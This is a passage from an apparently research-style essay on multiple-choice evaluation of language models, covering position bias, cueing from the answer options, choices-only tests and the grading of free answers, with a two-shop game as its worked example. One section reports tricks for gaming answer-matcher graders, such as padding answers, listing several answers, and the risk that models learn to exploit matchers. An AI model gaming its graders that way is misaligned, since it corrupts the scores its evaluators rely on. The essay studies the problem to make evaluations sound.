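In practice the floor is hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on how very weak test-takers do on each question, and there may be few of them. Fei and colleagues describe guessing parameters as usually poorly identified, meaning that quite different values fit the data about equally well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the floor at $1/k$, but this again assumes random guessing.

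The gain from the extra parameter is also modest. In tests by Fei and colleagues, adding it raised the share of unseen results that the statistical model predicted correctly from 81.6% to 82.3%, while *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found no consistent pattern as parameters were added. The method also needs many test-takers. Li, Tang and colleagues had results from more than 3,000 models, and a new strategic test with a dozen models has far too little data.

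### Position bias as a form of guessing

A language model that doesn't know the answer may fall back on a habit, such as choosing the first option. Fei and colleagues' statistical model accounts for this by giving each language model a set of position preferences, which count for more as questions get harder for it. Adding these preferences, along with separate terms for each option and for the language model's confidence, raised the share of correct predictions to 84.0%.

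Let $g_j$ be the share of questions with the key in position $j$, and $r_j$ the share of guesses that go to that position. If the habit has nothing to do with the content, the guesser's expected score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j r_j$$

A model that always picks A gets 60% on a two-option test where A is the key 60% of the time. If the keys are spread evenly, every $g_j$ is $1/k$ and the sum is $1/k$ no matter which positions the model favors, which is why evaluators shuffle the options. Shuffling is especially important when a model wrote the questions, because *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models tested put the key in position D too rarely.

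*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible sources of this habit. A model may prefer a letter, perhaps because "A" is more common in English than "D", or a position, such as the end of the list, which it has read most recently. Moving the correct answer around can't separate the two preferences if A always labels the first option. Balepur and colleagues suspect that models pick up such preferences from training questions in which options with certain patterns were often right.

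Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. They put every correct answer in position A, then in B, and so on, and recorded the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. These are some of their results in English, in percentage points, with extended thinking turned off.

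| | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples in prompt | Step by step | Step by step, five examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| **DeepSeek-V4** | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually shrinks the gap, though GPT-5.2 is an exception. The example answers in the prompt can make the gap much larger for a small model. The gap also varies by language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The researchers used only 1,425 questions in each language other than English, so luck could explain a gap of a point or two in those languages, but not one of 20.8 points.

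They call thinking models nearly immune, based on two DeepSeek models. Ku's results are consistent with this. Shuffling the answer options in the law school questions changed whether the model answered correctly on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the stronger models and 25–30% for two small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, but that proves little by itself, because even a strongly biased model keeps the same average score if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters before and after shuffling. The better evidence is that all eight models chose the five letters about equally often.

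The order of the options affects a model's answers more when the model is undecided. Jensen and colleagues found that Llama chose the second-listed option 65% of the time on their two-option arms control questions. On the proliferation questions, where the models nearly always rejected nuclear weapons, no model chose either position more than 50.2% of the time.

If "cooperate" had always come second, a Llama model with no preference between the actions could have appeared to favour cooperation by 65 to 35. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options so that each action appeared in each position about equally often, and the bias toward the second position cancelled out when they totalled the answers by action. The bias still affects individual answers and makes repeated runs disagree. With two options, showing each order equally often is better than shuffling at random, because a handful of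 random shuffles can all give the same order.

Shuffling the options can't recover correct answers that a model misses because it favours a certain position. Some lists also need to stay in order, such as a series of ascending numbers or a list that ends with "none of the above". Nor does shuffling remove biases unrelated to position. A model that favours the most cooperative-sounding action can still pick it wherever it appears, and a correct answer that is longer than the distractors is still the longest option after the shuffle.

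## What the answer options give away

The wording of the options can help a solver find the correct answer, whatever its position, without solving the question. Test researchers call this cueing. The usual check is a choices-only test, in which the model is given the options without the question. If it scores above chance, the options carry information about the correct answer. But some cues work only together with the question, so a model that scores at chance on this test may still get help from the options in the full test.

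### Five ways to the key

One school science question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the question from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the odd one out in a list of kitchen items. When they replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

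A model can also find the right answer by ruling out the others. To measure how much this adds to scores, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, combined the options from several questions about the same passage into one list. With five four-option questions, the model has to match each question with one of twenty options. A model that recognises the right answer, which is still in the list, should do as well as before, but one that relied on rejecting three weak distractors now has to reject nineteen options, including the right answers to the other questions.

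On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list of options doesn't explain these losses, because every text model scored at least as well as on the ordinary test when the researchers replaced the distractors with correct answers to unrelated questions.

Eltahir and colleagues call the loss "elimination credit", which may overstate the role of elimination. A model with only a vague sense of the right answer also does worse when more plausible options compete with it, even if it never eliminates anything. Whatever the cause, the ordinary format inflated weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Gemma 3 12B in the ordinary format but lower with the pooled list. The models answered with reasoning turned off or set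 to its minimum, so the losses may differ for models that reason at length.

Options also let a solver check answers instead of deriving one. Suppose a question about the two shops asked what probability $p$ of the rival opening in North would make both locations equally good for you, and offered 1/10, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Without the options, the solver has to set $3 - 2p$ equal to $2 + 4p$ and solve for $p$. With them, the solver can try each value until the two sides match, which happens at 1/6, where both are about 2.67.

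Working backwards from the options saves more effort in bigger games. If two players have ten actions each, finding every best response takes 180 payoff comparisons (for each player, nine for each of the other's ten actions). Checking whether one listed pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium takes at most 18. If a question lists four pairs and exactly one is an equilibrium, 54 comparisons are enough, because the fourth pair must be right if the first three fail.

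Sometimes the options give away the question itself. Four antibiotics, for example, suggest a question about treating an infection. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models the four options from medical test questions and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest models recovered about 25% of the questions. The aim was to find out whether the models had already seen the tests, but good guessing would explain the result equally well.

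Finally, a solver who gets a wrong result can still answer correctly by picking the nearest option. In the question above, someone who misreads the 6 in the two-shop table as a 5 will calculate 1/5, find that it isn't listed, and pick 1/6, which is right.

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere. In one condition the models picked one of four options, and in the other they wrote a program to compute the answer without seeing the options. On problems where a model's program was far off, the same model often reached the same wrong value when it had the options, then chose the closest one. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its own value wasn't listed.

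Even after the researchers corrected for guessing and accepted computed answers within 20% of the reference, models scored 20 to 39 points higher with options than without. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with options and 61.9% without. Faulty answer keys caused part of the gap, because a model that computes the true answer is marked wrong without options but may still pick the keyed answer from a list. Removing the faulty keys reduced the gap to between 12 and 27 points. The weakest models may also have lost points because they program badly, but Ran and colleagues found, using their own set of problems, that stronger models did about as well whether they wrote a program or answered in prose.

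### What the options reveal without the question

Chandak and colleagues tested how much the options of well-known tests give away by themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options with the question removed. If a test had its own training set, they trained the model on that. Otherwise they trained it on half of the test and scored it on the other half. The last column corrects the scores for guessing.

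| Test | Chance level | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% | 27% |

In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out of several options worked so well that a simple decision tree got almost 80% without reading the questions, as Raman and colleagues mention. The revised version was meant to fix this. It has one right and one wrong option, so neither can be the odd one out, but the wording still distinguishes the right option from the wrong one.

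MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. Its options reveal more about the correct answer than MMLU's do, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written distractors are a general cause of such clues.

These results show that correct answers and distractors differ systematically in wording. They probably understate the difference, since a better classifier might find more. They don't show whether models use these wording differences when they take the test normally. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question needs such clues less. The method also requires many training questions from the same source, which a new strategic test may not have.

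Stronger models don't need the training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the law's wording. Anyone who knows the civil code well can recognise the real wording without reading the question.

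Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. Ovcharov showed it each set of options in eight random orders and removed the questions on which it chose the correct answer at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, below the chance level of 25%. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, again with the question hidden. Filtering a test with one model can therefore leave many questions that a better model can answer from the options alone.

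A choices-only score also has to be corrected for position bias. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the same questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct answer to 29% of them. Its preference for A therefore explains what looks like a small leak.

Ovcharov ran the same check on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, and GPT-5.6 dropped to 22.8%. All the options there are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the stem. Similarly, nobody can tell whether "North" or "South" is better in the two-shop question without seeing the profits. Options such as "threaten to use nuclear weapons" and "open talks" can be judged on their own, so a choices-only check is much more important for a test that uses them.

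### Options before and after the reasoning

A choices-only test measures how much information the options contain. Measuring how much they add to an ordinary score requires asking the same questions with and without them. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and economics. Models saw the options alone, the question with its options, or the question alone. In a two-stage version, they reasoned about the question before seeing the options. The researchers also repeated the conditions that included options, with "none of the above" as one of the choices.

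Their measure of how much a model exploits the options is

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with the options, $A_{FT}$ is accuracy with free answers and $k$ is the number of options. Take a model that gets 90% with four options and 60% without:

$$E = (0.90 - 0.25) - 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.20$$

If the model had guessed blindly on the 40% of questions it can't answer without seeing the options, it would have got a quarter of them right and scored 70% overall. It scored 90%, so the options helped it in some way beyond blind guessing on another 20 of every 100 questions.

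That doesn't make all 20 illegitimate. If the model could use real knowledge of the subject to narrow each of the remaining questions down to two options, it would score 80% and $E$ would be 0.10, even if the options were perfectly written. A strict grader also raises $E$, because it may reject a right free answer that takes an unexpected form, which can't happen when the model picks from options. And a low $E$ for a very strong model may only mean that there was little left to gain. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the free answers right, so its $E$ on four-option questions couldn't have exceeded 0.17.

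Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and nearly all models gained more than blind guessing could explain. Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, compared with over 80% for some small models. These comparisons cover only questions whose free-form answers a program could grade, mostly numbers, formulas and short phrases.

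Multiple-choice scores still predicted free-answer performance well when models reasoned only before seeing the options, then named a letter immediately. This is hard to arrange for most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. The Qwen3 models let users switch reasoning off once the options appear, and they benefited more from seeing the options before they reasoned than any of the non-reasoning models did.

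In the two-stage version, models sometimes found the right answer and then named the wrong letter, so Raman and colleagues gave credit if either was right. They also subtracted what each model could get from the options alone. All but one of the models still did better when they had the options from the start, so cueing isn't limited to clues that a choices-only test can detect.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) applied the same idea to AI agents that search videos for evidence. On EgoSchema, a test on first-person videos, one agent scored 81.0% when it had the options from the start and 80.8% when it saw them only after searching. When it had to answer in its own words, one AI judge rated 18% of its answers as at least mostly correct and another rated 24%. The options evidently helped the agent much more in choosing its final answer than in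 searching for evidence.

Piercy and colleagues regard the score when the options are shown late as a fair measure of what the agent found. I am more cautious, because the agent can still eliminate options or pick the closest one at the end.

 Late options can't steer the search, but they can still give away the answer.

Options can also mislead a model, so a multiple-choice score can be too low as well as too high. HiToM tests whether a model can track nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, a skill that strategic reasoning also requires. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed HiToM's options and found that reasoning models improved substantially, while models without extended reasoning did worse. With the options in view, the reasoning models often stopped following the story step by step and looked for reasons to support one option or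 another.

### When a model works out the missing question

A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question is not necessarily cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied how models do this. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three tests, and all the models beat chance when shown only the options. GPT-5 did best, with 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

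They then sorted 180 samples of written reasoning on ARC from three of the models. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, rejected false statements (such as that rabbits eat mice), noticed how the options were related, or tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question and picked the correct answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer. Shallow reasoning was more common in the failures.

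The study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger shows that a test isn't necessarily broken when a model scores well after seeing only the answer options, since the model may be using knowledge that the test is meant to measure. The study gives weaker evidence about how the models reached their answers. Their written reasoning passed several checks, including one in which GPT-5 read the reasoning and correctly predicted the model's choice more than 90% of the time. But the researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence, and they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

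Their defence of choices-only success also works better for science than for strategy. Knowing what rabbits eat is part of biology, but the right action in a game with a payoff table depends on the numbers, which can't be worked out from knowledge about shops. A model that beat chance on many such questions without seeing the tables would have found a pattern in the test, perhaps that the correct answer is usually the action that sounds most cooperative.

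The studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes cueing worse. In the choices-only tests by Raman and colleagues, the worst reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger switched reasoning on and off in the same models, or prompted for it, and found a gain in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. Ovcharov asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step and found no clear gain when the question was hidden, although reasoning helped when the question was shown. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is the better test, so other differences between the models probably explain much of the gap that Raman and colleagues found.

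### "None of the above" and harder distractors

If the right answer may be missing, a solver can't safely choose whatever is left after elimination. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". On four-option tests, it replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest.

This reduced cueing. The reasoning models' lead over the other models when answering without the question shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the reason was that the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question in their written reasoning and chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time.

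The models chose the new option more selectively when they were given the question. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrongly chose it on only 6% of the questions that still included the correct answer. When the correct answer was missing, it chose the new option 58% of the time and a distractor the rest of the time.

In other experiments, too, models chose wrong answers when "none of these" was correct. Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answer from some QuALITY questions and added "none of these" to every question. Depending on the model, 10% to 56% of the "none of these" questions were answered with a distractor. The models also chose "none of these" on 9% to 27% of the questions that still had a right answer. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models answering questions about videos gave "none of the above" almost no probability, and were about as confident in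 a distractor as they had been in the right answer when it was available.

Adding "none of the above" makes answering by elimination riskier, but it also makes the score depend on how willing a model is to reject every listed answer. It doesn't suit the two-shop question, because the stem allows only two locations and one of them must be best. "None of the above" could be right only if the test writer left North off the list.

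The other common remedy is to use harder distractors, which MMLU-Pro was meant to provide. Raman and colleagues compared it with MMLU, adjusting for the number of options. Nearly all models benefited less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but reasoning models still benefited more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's. The comparison is rough because MMLU-Pro also dropped many easy questions.

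Chandak and colleagues instead found more leakage from MMLU-Pro. They trained their model on the options, so it could learn patterns that an untrained model might miss. A distractor can be hard to rule out by reasoning and still be easy to recognise by its style.

Ovcharov tried a different repair, replacing the distractors with right answers to other questions in the same area of law, so that all four options were real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, since a solver could do the opposite of what Sonnet does. That seems too harsh, because avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only about 28%. Still, the below-chance score means the repair replaced the old pattern in the options with one that leads Sonnet away from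 the right answer.

### Rules for writing options

Many of the rules teachers have for writing multiple-choice questions prevent cueing. The options should be similar in content and fit the question grammatically, and each wrong option should be plausible but clearly wrong. Replacing the car engine with a gas stove followed the rule about similar content.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber add that the same person or model should write both the right and wrong answers. In HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. The three researchers know of no test that is easier to solve from the options alone.

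They also recommend contrast sets, which are pairs of questions with the same options but different correct answers. The two-shop question can easily be paired this way by swapping the rival's profits, so that it earns more in North wherever you open, and leaving yours unchanged. The rival will now open in North, so your best response is South. A solver that sees only the options "North" and "South" can get both questions right only by luck. A solver that averages the rows answers South both times, so it gets only one right.

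*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned 19 such rules into a toolkit that uses language models to look for faulty questions. To check for shortcuts, three strong models see only the options, pick an answer and guess the question. The toolkit flags a question only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly without seeing them, but the toolkit flagged only 6%.

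That drop depends on treating it as harmless when a model infers the question from the answer options. The remaining questions may well test relevant knowledge, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model read the stem. The judge, GPT-5, is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut labels, compared with 64% if it had simply labeled every question sound.

In the audit of 12 benchmarks, removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of ten models, but removing questions that broke two or more writing rules moved some models by up to two places. Badly written questions may distort comparisons between models more than shortcuts do, at least on these tests.

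The audit also shows that repairs can introduce new faults. According to the toolkit, the share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that is also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, in a question about how an atomic number changes, the key is "zero" and one of the added distractors is "does not change". When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to fix flawed TruthfulQA questions, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the questions gained a new error.

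### Paying the rival to open in North

An option may also contain the idea the solver was supposed to come up with, and good wording can't solve this problem. Suppose the two shops could make a binding agreement before they open, and the question had a third option, to pay the rival to commit to North.

If the rival committed to North, you would open in South and earn 6, instead of 1 in North, and the rival would earn 1. Without a deal, you would open in North and earn 3, while the rival earned 4 in South. If you pay the rival $s$ to commit to North, you end up with $6 - s$ and the rival with $1 + s$. You gain only if $s$ is less than 3, and the rival only if $s$ is more than 3. Both of you could accept a payment of exactly 3, but it would leave you both as well off as before, so neither has a reason to make the deal. The total profit is 7 with or without the deal, and a payment only divides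 it differently.

You might try to get a lower price by threatening to open in South whatever happens, which would leave the rival with at most 3. But the rival has no reason to believe you, because if it opened in South, you would earn 2 there and 3 in North.

If the 6 in the table were 8, the solution without a deal would stay the same, but the deal would raise the total profit to 9, and any payment between 3 and 5 would make both of you better off. If you paid 4, you would end up with 4 instead of 3, and the rival with 5 instead of 4. The agreement would have to be enforceable, because once you are in South, the rival earns 3 there and only 1 in North, so it would prefer to keep your money and open in South anyway.

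A test writer could offer these options:

> A. Open in North, with no deal
>
> B. Open in South, with no deal
>
> C. Pay the rival 4 to commit to North, then open in South

A solver who reads option C learns that the rival can be paid to choose a particular location, which location to pay for, how much to pay and where to open afterwards. The solver then only has to check that 4 is more than 3 and that the rival would accept. A real shopkeeper would first have to notice that the rival's location is worth paying for, which is arguably the most strategic part of the problem.

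Option C is also the longest and the only one that involves a deal, so a model might pick it as the odd one out. A contrast set checks for this by changing a number in the table. A is correct when the number is 6, because paying 4 leaves you with only 2, and C is correct when it is 8. A model that always picks the deal gets one of the two right. A model that gets both right has probably compared the profits, but it hasn't shown that it would have thought of the deal without seeing it listed.

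## Withholding the options and grading free answers

To find out whether a solver would think of paying the rival, a tester can leave payment out of the question and ask what the solver would do. A free-answer version of a question keeps the stem but removes the options, so the model writes its own answer. This is also closer to ordinary use. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of the queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things. Nearly all ask for free-form text, which is harder to grade than a letter.

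### Ways to grade without a list

The simplest grader is a program that follows a fixed rule, such as searching the answer for the word "North" or recognising that 1/6 and 0.1667 are the same number. Rules work well on numbers and formulas but badly on ordinary wording. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared answers to factual questions with lists of reference answers. Requiring an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers. In the shop question, that looser rule would accept "anywhere but North" because it contains "North".

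In answer matching, a second model compares the free answer with the reference answer. This method handles differences in wording better and would accept "I'd keep away from the south side" as North. A judge model without a reference has to decide whether the answer is right using only the question and the free answer.

Another method keeps the options but shows them one at a time. The model labels each one true or false, and gets credit only if it labels the correct answer true and every distractor false. It can no longer get credit by picking the best option on the list, but it still doesn't have to produce its own answer.

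Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, because a judge without a reference more or less has to work out the answer first. A matcher only has to spot a paraphrase or convert a unit, so it can grade questions that it couldn't answer.

Chandak and colleagues give an exception, a question that asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop. A program can quickly check an answer by looking for a loop. Matching the answer with a reference means working out whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard. Nobody has proved that, but no known method is fast for every network. Matching would also reject a correct network that differs from the reference.

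The same thing happens when a strategy question asks for any Nash equilibrium of a game that has several. A matcher that has only one equilibrium as its reference may reject another correct one. A program can instead test the model's proposed pair of actions by checking whether either player would gain by switching.

### How closely each method agrees with the true grade

Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance:

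$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two gradings agree, and $m$ is the average of the shares they mark correct. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Correcting for chance matters because, if 70% of the answers are right, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. In that case $m$ is 0.85 and the chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.745, so pi is about −0.18.

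They began with the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can determine whether a free answer is correct. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
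| Each option judged true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option wording, options not shown | 0.07 |

A tiny model with the reference answer did much better than a huge one without it. Judging the options separately gave Qwen2.5-7B an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions correct. Comparing only the totals would have made them look equivalent.

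The comparison is somewhat unfair to the multiple-choice methods. The matchers graded the same answers whose true grades were known, while the multiple-choice methods had the model respond to a different prompt. Even two free answers from the same model wouldn't always agree. The 0.26 therefore measures how well picking the right option predicts giving the right free answer, and the prediction is poor. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free answer.

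No program can establish the true grade of a free answer on MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers independently graded answers from four models, 800 on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond. On the questions that made sense without options, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

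The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, because few people could check such specialised answers any other way. Their grades show that models can match answers to references as well as people can, but not that the references were correct or complete.

Removing the options changed the rankings of 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output moved down. Chandak and colleagues attribute the first three models' rise to their makers having tuned them for chat. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best of the models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, got 60%. The rankings hardly depended on which of three models did the matching.

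### Questions that need their options

A model screened the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro and kept 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. The human graders then approved 493 of a sample of 800. If that sample is typical, about 28% of the original questions would remain. Law, psychology and history lost the most, while questions with numerical answers were usually kept.

This suggests that tests of strategic reasoning would convert poorly to free answers. "Which of these opening offers is best?" can't be answered without the list, and many questions about judgement take that form. Filtering out such questions would probably leave mostly questions about payoff tables.

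Some questions can be reworded so that they work without their options. "Which of the following is the body cavity that contains the pituitary gland?" needs only a small change. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, a model rewrote 1,050 items as self-contained questions. The model was instructed not to hint at the answer, but where an item had several correct options, the new question specifies how many points the answer should include, so the solver knows when to stop looking.

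Other developers now choose the grader to suit the answer. In *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial exams, a rule grades the multiple-choice questions, a model matches the short answers, and an essay's score is the share of the answer key's main points it covers. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a study of model training, tries a rule first on most tasks and uses a matcher only when the rule can't confirm the answer. This order seems the sensible default for short strategic answers.

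### Errors and attempts to fool the matcher

Matchers tend to be too strict. Feng and colleagues tested one on 624 answers, and it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legislation, found the same pattern when people checked a model's grades: 10.8% of the answers were correct but marked wrong, and 0.9% were wrong but marked correct. An evaluator can largely trust a match, but should recheck a non-match if the question could have another right answer.

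Listing every acceptable answer in the reference helps a model grade free answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of models' uncertainty, found that a model grader agreed with a human on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions whose reference listed several.

A matcher can also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and told the graders to go by the reference anyway. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Older graders often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference because they relied on their own knowledge instead.

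Strategic tests may trigger this problem because test writers like to change the numbers in famous games. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player is a dominant strategy. If a test writer changes the payoffs so that cooperating is dominant, a matcher that relies on memory of the original game could mark "cooperate" wrong. A rule that compares the names of the actions avoids this error.

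Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could cheat the matcher. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tried padding answers, giving several answers when unsure, and putting a contradiction after the correct answer. These tricks generally lowered scores. But one small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, badly inflated scores, sometimes to 100%, so evaluators need to validate their matcher before using it.

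Grading answers as right or wrong was also safer than giving partial credit. When GPT-4.1 mini was the matcher on GPQA-Diamond, giving several answers turned a wrong mark into a right one on at most 4% of questions. With partial credit, giving several answers raised the mark on 33% to 49% of questions, though some of those increases may be noise. Khatore and colleagues used the same simple prompts on every question, so a model trained against a matcher might find a more effective way to raise its marks. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that excels only under matching.

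*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence for why references help. In its experiment, six model configurations graded the same answers to open exam questions from Taiwan with less and less guidance. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means the choice of grader makes no difference, was 0.880 with the official answer and detailed criteria, and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Without either, it fell to 0.628 and the marks rose. Without that guidance, the graders could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve, but not on questions they could only check against the key. No people graded these answers, so the experiment shows how consistent the models were with each other, not whether their marks were right.

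### Strategic answers with no single reference

A program can match or check a dominant action, an equilibrium or a probability. The payment deal from the previous section, in the version where you earn 8 in South against a rival in North, is almost as easy to grade. The reference answer should be to commit the rival to North for any payment between 3 and 5, and then open in South. If the reference were just "pay 4", a matcher might reject an offer of 3.50, which also leaves both shops better off.

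Two good negotiating plans may have almost nothing in common. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, asked 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation using a file of 15 documents. The exercise was based on a framework for identifying where the parties already agree, what interests lie behind their stated positions, and what the organisation can't concede. The researchers scored the written answers with a rubric developed by negotiators. Such a rubric measures how many of the necessary points a plan covers, but a plan that covers them all can still fail as soon as the other side refuses.

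Law examiners have the same difficulty, since a case may have several defensible solutions. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to make model graders agree with human graders. Nagl also concludes that grading against a single reference answer fails when an answer is different but defensible, and that no rubric-based model grader is yet robust to manipulation.

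Human graders often disagree, so matching their level of agreement is a low bar for a model. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest marks were 6.47 points apart on average on an 18-point scale. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts' agreement with each other on whether answers met rubric criteria was 0.589 on a chance-corrected scale similar to Scott's pi. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.605. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but many judgments were still open to dispute.

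A rubric may also fail to determine which plan is better. If it rewards both protecting staff and gaining access quickly but gives no weights, either a cautious plan or a bold one could be rated higher. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that a model judge can still agree with a human in such cases. High agreement then hides the fact that the judge applied weights the rubric doesn't contain. The alternative is to play the plan out against an opponent and score the result.

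### The two-shop question as a free-answer item

After the same description and table, the item could continue like this:

> 1. Where will you open?
>
> 2. Where do you expect the rival to open, and how likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that it opens in North?
>
> 3. Explain both answers in two or three sentences.

The first part adds nothing to the multiple-choice version, because the stem names both locations anyway.

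The second part records the solver's forecast, so a program can check whether the action follows from it. The best response switches from North to South at 1/6, or about 17%.

| Stated chance that the rival opens in North | Solver opens in North | Solver opens in South |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 17%** | sound forecast, best response | sound forecast, wrong response |
| **Above 17%** | right action, but not a best response to the forecast | best response to a poor forecast |

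A solver who averages the rows would forecast 50% and open in South. That forecast is poor, but South is a best response to it. The multiple-choice version gives full marks to a solver who expects the rival in North and opens there too, even though this earns 1 and South would have earned 6.

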